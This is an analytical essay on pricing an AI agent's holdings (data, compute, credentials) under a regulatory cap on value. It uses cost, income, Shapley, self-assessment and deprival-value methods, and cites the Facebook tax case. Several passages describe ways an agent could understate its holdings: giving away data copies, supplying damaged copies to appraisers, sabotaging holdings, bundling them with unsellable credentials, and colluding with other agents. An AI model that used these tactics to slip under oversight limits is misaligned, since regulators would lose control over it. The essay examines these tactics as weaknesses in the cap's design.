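If any buyer could rebuild the dataset quickly and lawfully for $0.2 million, its exchange value would have fallen to about that level, but the agent could still do everything with it that it could before. A cap fixed in money therefore gradually loosens as replacement costs fall. Ignoring its other holdings, the agent has $4 million of room under the cap after its cash is counted, enough for five such datasets at $0.8 million each or twenty at $0.2 million.

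National statisticians face the same fall in costs. ISWGNA reports that when the Australian Bureau of Statistics looked for a price index for data, it found that wages in the relevant industries had risen between 2006 and 2020, while the price of software made in-house had fallen by about 40%. It chose a weighted mix of the two. Statisticians use such an index to separate changes in price from changes in quantity, so that cheaper production does not look like a shrinking stock of data, but a cap on money value has no separate measure of quantity.

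A regulator could freeze the dataset's price at $0.8 million. An agent that spent $0.2 million building another like it would then add $0.8 million to its counted total, so it could not use cheap data to get around the cap. But over time, frozen prices stop matching the rates at which agents can convert one holding into another, and the regulator would have to choose a base year for every kind of data.

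The $0.2 million figure is doubtful. Two months ago, a buyer paid $1.0 million for one year's shared use of similar data, which it is unlikely to have done if it could have built an equivalent for a fifth of the price. Before a regulator accepts that $0.2 million figure, the operator should have to demonstrate the cheap rebuild on a fair sample of the records. Until then, $0.8 million is the better cost figure because invoices support it, but it measures past spending, not what the agent could earn from the data.

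## Pricing by expected income

The income method values a holding at the discounted sum of its expected income. If two datasets cost the same to collect but one is expected to earn millions and the other nothing, this method gives them different values, whereas the replacement-cost method can value them equally.

### Value without a sale

Buyers of a business asset normally pay for the income they expect it to bring in. Past sales and replacement costs are indirect evidence of that income, but some assets have neither. For example, nobody can rebuild a ten-year record of past purchases, and its owner may never have licensed it. The owner may still earn a steady income by selling forecasts based on the record. Of the three standard valuation methods, only the income method can be used to price it.

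Konialidis (2025), in *Employing the IVS to value Intellectual Property*, calls the income method the most common approach to valuing intangible assets. The draft *European Intangible Asset Valuation Standards* (2026), from the valuers' association TEGOVA, recommends it where an appraiser can reliably isolate, forecast and discount an asset's benefits. The draft limits the cost method to a few situations, such as when assets are replaceable or at an early stage.

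Under the European draft, market value should reflect an asset's "highest and best use", meaning the most valuable use that is technically feasible, reasonably probable and legal, whatever the present owner does with it. This rule would be useful to a regulator because an operator couldn't lower a dataset's valuation by leaving it idle. But the legality condition leaves a gap, because a password whose only lucrative uses are crimes would be valued at nothing.

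### From a forecast to a present value

The appraiser forecasts the income for each year, shrinks each amount according to how far off and how risky it is, and adds up the results:

V = I₁/(1 + r) + I₂/(1 + r)² + … + Iₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here I is the income in each year, n is the number of years the asset stays useful, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return an investor would demand for waiting and bearing the risk. At a rate of 10%, $1 million due in five years is worth about $621,000 today. At 25% it is worth about $328,000.

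An appraiser can allow for risk by lowering the forecast or by raising the discount rate. IVAS's *Valuation of Intangible Assets*, a guidance note for valuers in Singapore, warns against doing both, because that would count the same risk twice. It also says that a single intangible asset is generally riskier than the business that uses it. The European draft likewise tells valuers not to apply a company's overall rate automatically to one of its assets.

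### Royalties the owner does not pay

The income from a single asset is hard to isolate when a business earns its money from many assets at once. The relief-from-royalty variant gets round this by asking what the business would have to pay to license the asset if it did not own it. It has four steps:

1. Forecast the revenue from products that depend on the asset, for as long as the asset stays useful.
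2. Choose a royalty rate, the share of that revenue that an unrelated owner would charge for a licence.
3. Multiply the two to get each year's avoided fee, and adjust for tax, since a business can usually deduct licence fees.
4. Discount the yearly amounts and add them up.

Suppose that products built on the example agent's dataset bring in $10 million a year for five years, most of which the agent passes on to its suppliers and operator. Ignoring tax, the dataset's value depends on the royalty and the discount rate as follows:

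| Royalty | Discounted at 25% | Discounted at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of revenue | $0.54 million | $0.76 million |
| 8% of revenue | $2.15 million | $3.03 million |

The royalty affects the value far more than the discount rate does here. Raising the royalty from 2% to 8% multiplies the value by four, while cutting the discount rate from 25% to 10% multiplies it by about 1.4. The higher royalty alone adds $1.61 million to the lowest figure, and the lower discount rate alone adds $0.22 million. The remaining $0.66 million of the gap between the lowest and highest figures appears only when both change, because the lower rate then applies to larger royalties.

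Changing the useful life widens the range further. A three-year life reduces the lowest figure to $0.39 million, and a ten-year life raises the highest to $4.92 million. Even with the life fixed at five years, the dataset and the agent's $1 million of cash total either $1.54 million or $4.03 million. Under the $5 million cap, that leaves $3.46 million or $0.97 million for the compute, the credential and the newsletter.

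Both royalty rates are defensible. IVAS describes three ways to derive a rate, and two of them give roughly these figures. One uses comparable licences. Licence B, the one-year-old deal in the earlier comparison, cost its buyer $2.4 million for three years, or $0.8 million a year, which is 8% of the $10 million revenue. The other adds a return to the cost of creating the asset. The dataset cost $0.8 million to collect, and recovering that over five years with a 10% return takes about $0.21 million a year, or 2% of revenue.

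This weakens the claim that the income method can price something unique. An 8% royalty taken from a licence is only as reliable as the comparison with that licence, and a 2% royalty taken from costs cannot show that the data earns more than it cost. The third way is to split the expected profit between the asset's owner and its user. This requires neither a similar licence nor a record of costs, but the appraiser has to decide how much of the profit comes from the data.

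### The business with and without the asset

In the with-and-without variant, the appraiser forecasts the profits of the business with the asset and again without it, then discounts the difference to present value.

Suppose the example agent's products make a profit of $1.5 million a year with the dataset and $0.6 million without it. If nothing can replace the data, the agent loses $0.9 million a year for five years, a loss with a present value of $3.02 million at a 15% discount rate. But a business that loses an asset usually looks for a substitute. Suppose the agent could spend $0.8 million in the first year on rebuilding the data, restoring its profit to $1.1 million in the second year and $1.5 million from the third. The dataset is then worth $1.78 million, which covers the rebuilding cost and the profit lost in the meantime. If the agent could rebuild the data instantly, it would lose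 no profit, and the method would give the $0.8 million replacement cost.

The forecast of income without the asset describes something that has not happened, so records can't settle a dispute about it. An operator who wants a low figure can claim that a substitute is quick and cheap to find. The forecasts should describe a typical buyer's business, because forecasts based on the agent's own plans would measure the asset's value to its holder instead of its exchange value.

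This variant also creates a problem for a cap, because adding up the values of separate assets can count the same profit twice. If the products need both the dataset and the reserved compute, removing either one loses the entire profit, so the formula assigns that full profit to each. The European draft describes a method that deducts a charge for every other asset that helps to earn the income. Appraisers can also value the whole group of assets together, which should suit a cap because it needs only the total.

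### Facebook v. Commissioner

The most detailed public test of these choices is the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). In 2010 Facebook, now Meta, agreed with its Irish subsidiary to share the cost of developing its platform. The subsidiary received a license to Facebook's existing technology, its brand and its rights relating to users, advertisers and app developers, including their data, for every country except the United States and Canada. The subsidiary had to pay for the license, and a lower price meant less taxable income in the United States.

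Facebook valued the package at $6.3 billion, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) valued it at $19.945 billion. Facebook's figure included $4.1 billion for the rights relating to users, advertisers and developers, according to the U.S. Tax Court's opinion (*United States Tax Court Reports*, 2025).

The tax rules contain an income method that resembles the with-and-without variant. It compares what the subsidiary would earn under the deal with what it would earn under its best realistic alternative, usually an ordinary licence that leaves the risk of developing the technology with the parent. The difference is the price of the package. The court accepted this method but rejected several of the IRS's inputs.

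| Input | IRS | Facebook at trial | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of worldwide revenue in 2013 | $10.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Discount rate for the deal | 14.44% | 19.36% | 17.7% |
| Subsidiary's return for selling advertisements | Costs plus 8% | 21.3% of revenue | Costs plus 13.9% |
| Value of the package | $19.945 billion | $6.3 billion | About $7.786 billion |

The two revenue forecasts came from the same presentation to Facebook's board. The finance team had predicted about $8 billion for 2013 from advertising and in-app payments. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, raised the target to $10 billion to challenge the staff, and the team filled the gap with $1.9 billion of "Other Revenue" from products that nobody had identified. The court excluded the $1.9 billion, partly because it was an aspiration and partly because the subsidiary should not pay for things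 Facebook had not yet invented. An investment bank considering a purchase of Facebook shares had cut the 2013 forecast to $6.8 billion. Actual revenue that year was $7.9 billion.

Facebook had given the $10 billion forecast to the accountants who valued its shares for staff pay, and in 2013 it told the IRS that this was the most likely scenario. The court preferred the conflicting testimony of the people who had prepared the forecast.

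For the discount rate, both sides used a standard formula:

r = 3.55% + beta × 6.7%

The first number is the return on a safe government bond and the last is the extra return that investors expect from shares. Beta measures how strongly an investment moves with the stock market. Facebook had no listed shares in 2010, so nobody could observe its beta.

The IRS's main expert, Scott Newlon, used a beta of 1.178 from eight listed companies, which gives a discount rate of 11.44%. He added three percentage points because Facebook was still private and its foreign business was young. The court agreed with his reasons but found no evidence for the size of the addition. Facebook's experts used a beta of 2.36, estimated from private companies backed by venture capital. The court doubted that figure too, because the data ended in 2005 and included firms very different from Facebook, such as Build-A-Bear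 Workshop.

The choice of discount rate has a large effect because much of the expected income lay many years ahead. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $26 today at Newlon's rate and $17 at the rate Facebook favoured. The court described itself as "fishing through the record" for a rate between 16.95% and 18.49%. It adopted the 17.7% in Facebook's original tax documents because that figure almost exactly matched the midpoint of the range.

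Sanjay Unni, Facebook's main valuation expert, lowered his estimate of the package's value from $8.6 billion in his first report to $8.0 billion in his second and $5.9 billion at trial. Over the same period, he raised his discount rate from 17.22% to 20.03% and changed his method. Newlon did not change his estimate, but the court called his deduction for future company purchases "a results-oriented adjustment in search of a rationale". The court concluded that both men were advocating a position.

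The court's own $7.786 billion is provisional. The court calculated it by putting the corrected inputs into a spreadsheet version of Newlon's model, which the judge admitted the court did not understand in detail. The opinion left the exact value to later calculations, which Facebook was still contesting in August 2025 (Olivo, 2025, *Facebook Urges Tax Court To Toss IRS' Royalty Calculations*). The IRS has since used a rule on later adjustments to raise Meta's income for 2017 to 2019, which Meta calls a second attempt at the same case (Law360, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*).

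The case supports the income method to some extent. Once the court had settled the inputs, it got a usable figure for a package with no comparable sale. But the figure came nearly fifteen years after the deal, and the court had board papers, bank files and more than half a dozen experts to draw on. The court also valued the package as a whole, so its opinion gives no separate price for the user data.

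As with the cost method, a regulator could fix some of the inputs in advance. The discount rate is the easiest to fix, but this would help only a little for the example dataset, because its value would still vary with the royalty rate. At the court's 17.7% discount rate, the dataset is worth $0.63 million with a 2% royalty and $2.52 million with an 8% royalty. The higher figure is easier to defend because the licence is better evidence than past costs of what the data could earn, but it depends on a revenue forecast that the operator would probably supply.

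### What a dataset adds to a model

Revenue is even harder to forecast when data earns money only by improving an AI model, so machine learning researchers have tried to measure the improvement itself. The simplest test is to train a model with the dataset and again without it. The difference in performance is the dataset's marginal contribution.

That contribution depends on what the model has already learned from. If two owners hold identical data, removing either one's copy changes nothing, so the test values both copies at zero even though the model would be much worse with neither. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, deals with this by averaging the contribution over different subsets of the other data. It measures how much each training example contributes to a model's performance (*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, 2026). Other researchers apply the same idea to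 whole datasets and their owners.

Imagine the owners adding their data one at a time, and note how much the model improves when owner i joins. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

Here S is the group of owners who joined before i, and V is the performance of a model trained on their data. According to *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025), this is the only measure in which the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, a useless contributor gets nothing, and shares calculated for separate tasks can be added together. The first property would prevent the double counting that occurs in the with-and-without variant.

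Data Shapley divides a total but does not put a dollar value on it. V is usually a measure such as test accuracy, so the appraiser still needs an income forecast to convert a gain in accuracy into dollars.

Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation. Thirty owners can form more than a billion groups, and an exact answer requires measuring a model's performance for each one. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025) calls the exact calculation infeasible and averages over a sample of groups instead. Other researchers have developed estimates that take less computation, including one that needs only a single training run. A regulator who accepts an estimate must also specify how the appraiser draws the sample, because a dataset tends to look more useful when added to a small group than to a large one that already contains similar data.

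### When others hold the same data

Many people can use the same data without using it up, but the price of a dataset depends on who else has it. If someone copies the example agent's dataset, the agent still has the data, but its expected income may fall. A customer who already has the data won't pay for it, and a rival with a copy can sell a competing product.

Suppose a dataset would add $3 million to the value of a model. A sole owner has a Shapley value of $3 million, two owners with identical copies have $1.5 million each, and three have $1 million each. If owners are paid their Shapley values, one of two owners could submit the same data under two names, so that there appear to be three owners, and collect $2 million instead of $1.5 million.

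*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a related trick, the "shell company attack", in which an owner divides its data among subsidiaries to raise their combined value. It proposes valuing each data point separately and adding up the values in each group, so that regrouping the points doesn't change their total value. An owner could still gain by adding copies, since it would then hold two of three identical points instead of one of two. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no mechanism can both follow the Shapley value exactly and be immune to every use of false names. It proposes grouping the names that evidence links to one provider, so its effectiveness depends on the quality of that evidence.

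These papers mostly address owners who want a high value because it determines their pay. Under a cap, the appraised party wants a low value, and can get one by giving away copies. If the example agent were the sole owner of that $3 million dataset and gave copies to two friendly agents, its counted value would fall to $1 million, leaving it $2 million more room under its cap. The three agents' combined total would still be $3 million, even though all three could now use the data. An operator could also give the appraiser a damaged copy; *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* lists obscuring data among the ways providers cheat.

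Other data can raise or lower a dataset's value. For example, medical records may be of little use until someone publishes the matching genetic data. The owner of the records could then exceed its cap without acquiring anything.

A regulator could remove the reward for giving copies away by valuing each dataset as if the agent were its only owner. The example agent's copy would then be valued at $3 million no matter how many other copies existed. But the same rule would also value a free public encyclopedia as if the agent were its only owner, so the regulator would need to exempt public data. An operator could then qualify for the exemption by publishing its dataset.

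## Letting the holder name a price at which it must sell

The experts in the Facebook case disagreed by billions of dollars about the same package. Another proposal needs no appraiser. The holder declares a value for each holding, that value counts towards the cap, and anyone who offers the declared sum can buy the holding. A low declaration leaves more room under the cap, but the holder may then have to sell the holding for less than it is worth.

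### From a Danish toll to a tax on all property

Denmark once charged passing ships a toll on their cargo. At least one Danish king claimed the right to buy any cargo at its declared value, according to History Today's *Elsinore and the Danish Sound Dues*. A shipowner who understated the value to save on the toll could have to sell the cargo at that price.

The modern version comes from the economist Arnold Harberger, who wanted property taxes to reflect true economic values. In *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America* (1965), he proposed that owners publicly declare the value of their property and be required to sell to any bidder who offers "say, 20 percent more". He called the scheme "essentially foolproof". To lawyers who disliked forced sales, he replied that owners who declare the price at which they would sell should not mind getting 20% more. But the 20% margin lets an owner who would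 sell for no less than $1.2 million safely declare $1 million.

Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, would extend the scheme to most kinds of property. Their main concern is owners who hold out for a high price and block sales that would benefit both sides. They argue that judges and officials can only guess at people's valuations, which are private information. Under their scheme, owners list their possessions in a public register, pay a yearly tax on the values they declare, and must sell at those values. Anyone may take an unlisted item for nothing, which would give outsiders a reason to look for hidden holdings. In *Property Attachments*, the property scholar Lee Anne Fennell describes the result as putting everyone's belongings "perpetually on the block".

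The tax discourages owners from naming too high a price, and the duty to sell discourages them from naming one that is too low. Suppose an item has a 30% chance each year of attracting a buyer who values it more than its owner does, and the tax rate is also 30%. An owner who adds $1,000 to a truthful price gains $300 on average from a possible sale but pays $300 more in tax, so exaggerating brings no profit. An owner who names less than the truthful price risks having to sell at a loss. Posner and Weyl conclude that owners do best by naming a truthful price when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale.

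They would still set a lower rate for most assets, 5% to 10% a year, because the tax also discourages improvements. An owner who could spend $75,000 to make a property worth $100,000 more would keep only $70,000 of the gain under a 30% tax.

### The best declaration under a cap

Under a value-denominated cap, which has no tax rate, a high declaration leaves the agent less room for other holdings. The value of the lost room depends on what else the agent would hold.

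Let v be what a holding is worth to its holder. There is one possible buyer, whose own value lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and who buys if that value exceeds the declared price p. Each unit of declared value uses cap room worth m to the holder. The holder's expected payoff is:

p(1 − p) + pv − mp

The first term is the price multiplied by the chance of a sale. The second is the value of the holding multiplied by the chance of keeping it. The third is the cost of the cap room, which the holder bears either way, because cash from a sale counts towards the cap too. The payoff is highest where its slope, 1 − 2p + v − m, is zero:

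p = (1 + v − m)/2

This equals v only if m = 1 − v, which is the chance that the buyer values the holding more than the holder does. That is Posner and Weyl's condition, with m in place of the tax rate.

Suppose that 1 stands for $5 million and that the example agent's dataset is worth $3 million to it, so v = 0.6.

| Value of one dollar of cap room (m) | Best declaration (p) | In dollars | Chance of a sale |
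|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.8 | $4.0 million | 20% |
| $0.40 | 0.6 | $3.0 million | 40% |
| $1 | 0.3 | $1.5 million | 70% |

An agent with plenty of room under its cap overstates the value in the hope of a profitable sale. An agent at its cap may have to give up a dollar of other assets for each dollar it declares, with nothing in return. In that case m is about 1, and the agent does best to declare half the true value, even though it will probably lose the dataset. A tightly binding cap therefore gives the agent a reason to understate the value despite the duty to sell. That reason is weaker if the operator can withdraw the agent's surplus cash and use it elsewhere, because less is lost by making room under the cap.

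A regulator can't simply set m to the truthful level, because that level depends on v, the figure the declaration is supposed to reveal. Weyl and Zhang (2021), in *Depreciating Licenses*, note a similar difficulty with self-assessed fees. The best rate differs between owners, and a rate that is too high makes an asset less likely to go to whoever values it most.

A charge that changes with the declared price could solve this. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, describe a result by the economists Plassmann and Tideman that an owner does best to declare their true value if the charge on each extra dollar declared equals the chance of a sale at that price. In the example that charge is 1 − p, which makes the slope v − p, so every holder does best to declare v. But the regulator would need to know how much each agent values cap room and how buyers'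 values are distributed, and a thin market offers little evidence of that distribution.

A better defense of the scheme is that if the agent offers the dataset at $1.5 million and nobody buys it, then nobody else thinks it is worth more than that. The declared price understates what the dataset is worth to the agent, but not its exchange value. This argument is convincing if buyers know about the holding, can judge its value, and can take it away from the agent. Few of the example agent's holdings meet all three conditions.

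### Taiwan and the missing buyer

The calculation assumed that a buyer always appears. If one appears only with probability q, the best declaration is:

p = (1 + v − m/q)/2

An agent declares a lower price when a buyer is unlikely to appear, just as it does under a tight cap. Suppose a dollar of room under the cap is worth 10 cents to the agent. It would declare $3.75 million for its $3 million dataset if a buyer were certain to appear, but $1.5 million if the chance were 10%. Below about 6%, it would declare a price of zero.

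Landowners in Taiwan faced a similar choice between 1954 and 1977, when they declared their own land values and the government could take land at the declared price. *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (Chang, 2012) found that most of them declared less than market value. The main reason was that the chance of losing the land was much lower than the tax rate. In one version of the rules, described by Taiwan Today, most tax rates ran from 1.5% to 7%, so the government would have had to take a substantial share of all land every year to give owners a financial reason to declare the full value.

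That version also relied on appraisers. If an owner's declaration was at least 20% below the official assessment, the government could buy the land at the declared value or tax it at the assessed one, so officials could correct a low figure without buying the land. According to a review on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Chang concluded in a later book that fair market value plus bonus payments is the least bad basis for compensating owners whose land the government takes.

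Posner and Weyl's supporters can fairly object that the threat of a forced purchase in Taiwan came from the government, whereas Posner and Weyl's scheme lets anyone buy. More potential buyers might well have led landowners to declare higher values, since land is easy to inspect and transfer. It is less clear that letting anyone buy would help with a private dataset that few people know exists.

*Taxation and Valuation* suggests creating the threat artificially. An owner posts a price and pays an annual tax of, say, 2% of it. Each year there is also a 2.5% chance that the tax office auctions the right to buy the property at that price. The chance of exposure is then higher than the tax rate, the reverse of Taiwan's problem. A regulator could hold similar lotteries for agents' holdings, but they would need bidders who wanted the holdings and would have to be frequent if cap room were valuable.

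Later field evidence is hard to find, but DeSantis and colleagues tested self-assessment in a laboratory. Students in groups of four each declared a price for a plot of land, and a computer bought all four plots if their value to it was more than the total declared price. The tax followed Plassmann and Tideman's rule. Despite the tax, 94.2% of declarations exceeded the plot's value to its owner. But when a sale was worthwhile, buyers got all four plots 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% under ordinary bargaining. *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (2022) also found more completed purchases, both with a complex tax like this one and with a simpler flat rate.

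These students made the opposite error from Taiwan's landowners. Most seem to have treated the declaration as an opening bid. They could have avoided the tax entirely by agreeing on prices too high for any buyer, but only three of the thirty groups had members who discussed the tax advantages of colluding. AI agents that can do the calculation may be more likely to notice such opportunities.

### Holdings that can't change hands

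Reserved compute suits the scheme best because two parties can't use the same GPU-hour and anyone can look up the rental price. Whoever took over the example agent's contract would pay $2 an hour instead of $4, saving about $3.5 million if they used every hour. If the agent declared a price of $0.5 million, someone would probably buy the contract quickly. But the scheme works only if the contract is transferable, and an operator could choose one that isn't.

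The dataset is much harder to value because the agent can sell it and keep a copy. If the copy is as useful to the agent as before, v drops out of the formula, and the best declaration is (1 − m)/2. At m = 0.4 the agent would declare $1.5 million instead of the truthful $3 million, and at m = 1 it would declare zero. If the buyer's copy reduces the agent's income, the best declaration is somewhat higher.

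A rule could require the agent to delete its copies after a sale, but nobody can easily prove that no copy remains. Inspection is also a problem, because Posner and Weyl would let a prospective buyer freeze the price during an inspection for a fee of perhaps 1%. A rival could then examine a $3 million dataset for $30,000 and decline to buy it.

*A Harberger Tax on Patents*, a post on the blog arpitrage, proposes self-assessment for patents. Self-assessment suits patents better than secret data, because a patent is a registered right to exclude others and its seller loses that right. Weyl and Zhang now favour regular auctions of licences over self-assessment, but say it is unclear whether such auctions would work for assets that many people can use at once.

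If a holding is useless to everyone else, no ordinary buyer would take it, so the agent can declare a value of zero. A speculator might still take it for nothing and sell it back at a high price, but this fails if the agent has a copy. An agent could also deliberately make a holding useless to others, for example by replacing the labels in a dataset with a private code. Posner and Weyl argue that owners have no reason to sabotage their property when the tax is below the turnover rate, because they then declare more than their true value and profit from a sale. Under a tight cap, the agent declares less than its true value, so it would lose from a sale and has a reason to sabotage the holding to prevent one.

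The agent can't lawfully transfer the administrator credential without the client's consent. A duty to sell it would be either unenforceable or dangerous, since the buyer might be someone the client would never have given access. The agent can sell the newsletter's subscriber list, but the readers may not trust the buyer, and the agent could start another newsletter and invite the same people. Posner and Weyl would tax reputations and brand names lightly, partly because these assets need constant care. A cap that counted them at a discount would give agents a reason to move wealth into them.

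Bundling helps when assets are worth a different amount together than the sum of their separate values. Posner and Weyl imagine a painting in three panels, worth $1 million each separately and $10 million together. An owner who had to price each panel alone would need to declare at least $9 million for each, or $27 million in all, so they let the owner list the set at one price. An agent could likewise list a dataset together with the compute it needs, which would avoid counting the same profit twice. But the agent could also bundle the dataset with a credential that nobody can buy, which would protect both from sale.

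### Buyers who cooperate with the holder

Posner and Weyl acknowledge that an owner and the only likely buyer may collude. The owner declares a low value, and the buyer promises to pay more than that if it ever buys, in return for a share of the tax saved. Posner and Weyl consider such deals fragile because the buyer can break the promise and take the property at the declared price. They add that even a successful deal mainly reduces government revenue, while the duty to sell still helps property reach the people who value it most.

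The second reply does not help with a cap, because the purpose there is to get the value right. The first is also weaker when agents deal with each other repeatedly. If two agents are the only likely buyers of each other's data, each can declare a low value and refrain from buying the other's data, knowing that the other would respond to a forced purchase with one of its own.

### A board's valuation without a duty to sell

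American merger law also lets an interested party supply the value, but it gives no one the right to buy at that value. Companies must notify the government of acquisitions above a certain size, so an acquirer that wants to avoid filing benefits from a low valuation. The regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 801.10*, requires the acquirer's board to determine fair market value "in good faith" where that measure applies. Federal Trade Commission staff told one filer that the valuation must also be commercially reasonable, but that they don't require or endorse any particular method (FTC, 2023).

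Another filer asked the FTC to confirm that a good-faith valuation by the board below $53.1 million would remove the duty to file, even if the buyer ended up paying more. For purchases of assets, the rule partly guards against low valuations by using the agreed price if it is above fair market value. An agent that already holds a dataset isn't buying it, so a cap that copied the rule would usually have no agreed price to use.

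Unlike a duty to sell, a good-faith valuation can cover holdings that nobody else could take over. But a board that picks a low figure doesn't risk losing the asset, so the good-faith rule has to rely on penalties and the board's honesty. For the example agent, a duty to sell could strongly discourage understating the value of the compute, if the contract is transferable. It would have little effect on the declared value of the dataset and almost none on that of the credential.

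## Measuring what a holding is worth to its holder

Under a duty to sell, the example agent's administrator credential has a declared value of almost nothing, because nobody else can take it over. Some economists and AI researchers would object to asking for a sale price at all, rather than to this method of finding one. If a cap is meant to limit what an agent can do, a holding's sale price matters less than its value to the holder, which is how much worse off this particular agent would be without it, given its aims and its other holdings.

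### The owner's loss

*The valuation of property* (Bonbright, 1937) defines the value of a property to its owner as the whole loss, direct and indirect, that the owner would expect to suffer if someone took it away.

Judges need to know what a property is worth to its owner when a government takes land. The Supreme Court of Canada once asked what a prudent owner would pay for a property "rather than be ejected from it", with everything else unchanged. It saw no need to imagine a market sale, since it could look at the owner's real interest in carrying on the business. An appraiser could adapt this test to an agent by supposing that the agent has lost a credential and asking how much cash would make up for the loss. This is better than asking what the agent would pay to get the credential back, because an agent with $1 million of cash can't pay more than that, however much the credential is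 worth to it.

Accountants turned Bonbright's idea into a rule, deprival value:

deprival value = the lower of replacement cost and recoverable amount

recoverable amount = the higher of net sale price and value in use

Value in use is the present value of the income from keeping an asset and using it. A sensible owner who loses a useful asset will replace it if that is worthwhile, so the loss can't exceed the replacement cost. If replacement isn't worthwhile, the owner loses the asset's value in use or the proceeds from selling it, whichever is greater.

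For example, the agent has reserved 1,752,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, when the open-market price is $4. Suppose that half of those hours each bring in $5 and the other half $3. Without the reservation, the agent would still rent the first half, paying $2 more per hour, or $1.752 million in total. It would not rent the second half at $4, so it would lose its $1 profit on each of those hours, or $0.876 million. The reservation is therefore worth about $2.6 million to the agent. Multiplying all the hours by the $2 discount would overstate that value at $3.5 million.

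Official reports in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada backed deprival value in the 1970s, when inflation had made historical costs useless, but interest then faded. In 2012 the accounting standard-setter for governments, which works under the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), proposed deprival value for operational assets, those an organisation holds to use. Critics object that the method is complicated, that value in use is subjective, and that two owners can report different values for the same thing.

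Professional valuers distinguish between the two ideas. IVSC calls value to a particular owner "investment value" and says that it does not presume an exchange. According to IVSC, a valuer might need it, for example, to support investment decisions or to review an asset's performance. In both cases the owner usually wants an accurate answer, whereas an operator near its cap does not.

According to IVSC, market value leaves out owner-specific factors such as unique synergies with the owner's other assets, legal rights that nobody else has, and a unique ability to exploit the asset. That ability may be what worries a regulator about a capable AI agent. IVSC's 2026 draft of its next standards keeps these definitions almost word for word.

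### Why the sale price is a floor

If an agent can sell a holding, the holding is worth at least the sale price to it, less the cost of selling. The proof is short. Let W(H, m) be the best result the agent can achieve, judged by its own aims, with other holdings H and cash m. Write H + x when it also has the item x. The value of x to the agent is the sum v that would exactly make up for losing it:

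W(H, m + v) = W(H + x, m)

Now suppose the agent can sell x for s and that selling costs c. Selling is one of the things it can do with x, so its best result with x is at least as good as its result after a sale:

W(H + x, m) ≥ W(H, m + s − c)

The two lines together imply that v in cash does the agent at least as much good as s − c in cash. More cash is always better for the agent, so v ≥ s − c.

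A similar argument gives a ceiling. If the agent could buy an equivalent at once for r, then r in cash would fully make up for the loss, so v can't be more than r. Hence:

s − c ≤ v ≤ r

If the agent has to wait for the replacement, the ceiling rises by whatever it loses in the meantime.

The floor depends on the agent being able to sell. An operator can forbid sales, in which case the floor doesn't hold for an agent that obeys. A regulator worried about disobedient agents should probably count the possible sale anyway. Selling costs can also make a holding worth slightly less to its holder than its market value, because IVSC doesn't deduct them from market value. A dataset with a market value of $1.0 million and selling costs of $0.1 million might be worth only $0.9 million to its holder.

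If the agent can't sell the holding, its exchange value is zero and the floor is uninformative, but the holding may still be worth a lot to the agent. Suppose the example agent has $5 million of saleable assets, and losing its administrator credential would cost it $3 million. It complies with a $5 million cap on exchange value, but its holdings are worth about $8 million to it. Political access is a more familiar example, and it can cost far less than it yields.

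So a cap on exchange value tends to permit too much. The excess is small when anyone can buy and sell the holding cheaply, but it has no upper limit when nobody can.

### Zero price and positive value

Facebook charges its users nothing, and a user would have trouble lawfully selling a personal account. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) measured what access was worth to users by offering them money to give it up for a month. The median American user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Some of the choices took effect, so a participant who named too low a figure risked losing Facebook for less than it was worth to them.

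An agent also collects free accounts and services, and a cap on exchange value would count most of them as zero. But the experiment is harder to run on an agent than on a person. The offer is credible only if it is sometimes carried out, which means cutting off a working system's access for a month. An agent near its cap would also gain from giving a low valuation, unlike the participants.

### Two votes out of a hundred

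The value of a holding can depend on what other people hold. Suppose a company's 100 voting shares are held in blocks of 49, 49 and 2, and a decision needs 51 votes. No block can win alone, but any two can, since even a large block and the small one together have 51 votes.

The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting the combinations of other voters that would lose without that voter but win with it. Here, each of the three holders can join four combinations of the other two: neither, one, the other, or both. Its votes change the outcome in two of the four, when exactly one of the others is in favour. The count is the same for all three, so each has a Banzhaf share of one third, although one of them holds only 2% of the votes.

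The lawyer John Banzhaf devised the index in the 1960s to criticise weighted voting on a county board near New York City, where one member had 21 of the 115 votes but could never change a result. A small transfer of shares can also take away a holder's power. If the second large holder in the example sells two shares to the first, the blocks become 51, 47 and 2. The first holder then wins every vote alone, and the holder of the small block has no power, despite having bought and sold nothing.

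If the shares trade at $10,000 each, a cap based on the quoted price values the small block at $20,000. A quoted price is Level 1 evidence, the most trusted kind, but here it badly understates the block's power.

That is partly a problem with the quoted price, not with exchange value. Either large holder could gain sole control by buying the small block, and would lose all its power if the other bought it. If sole control is worth $600,000 to each of them, each might bid close to that in an auction for two shares with a quoted price of $20,000. An appraiser estimating what a willing buyer would pay should therefore arrive at far more than the quoted price.

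IVSC has a separate measure, equitable value, for a fair price between two identified parties. One of its examples is a shareholding in an unlisted company, where the fair price depends on what the two parties already hold. An appraiser who uses equitable value for a cap must know who owns the other blocks of shares, and an agent's operator may not know that.

### The encrypted file and its key

Suppose an agent holds an encrypted file and the only key that opens it. Together they are worth $4 million. Without the key the file is noise, and without the file the key opens nothing. Ways of valuing the two items separately give very different totals:

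| Method | File | Key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price of each item alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent's loss if it loses one item and keeps the other | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Shapley value, averaging over both orders of arrival | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

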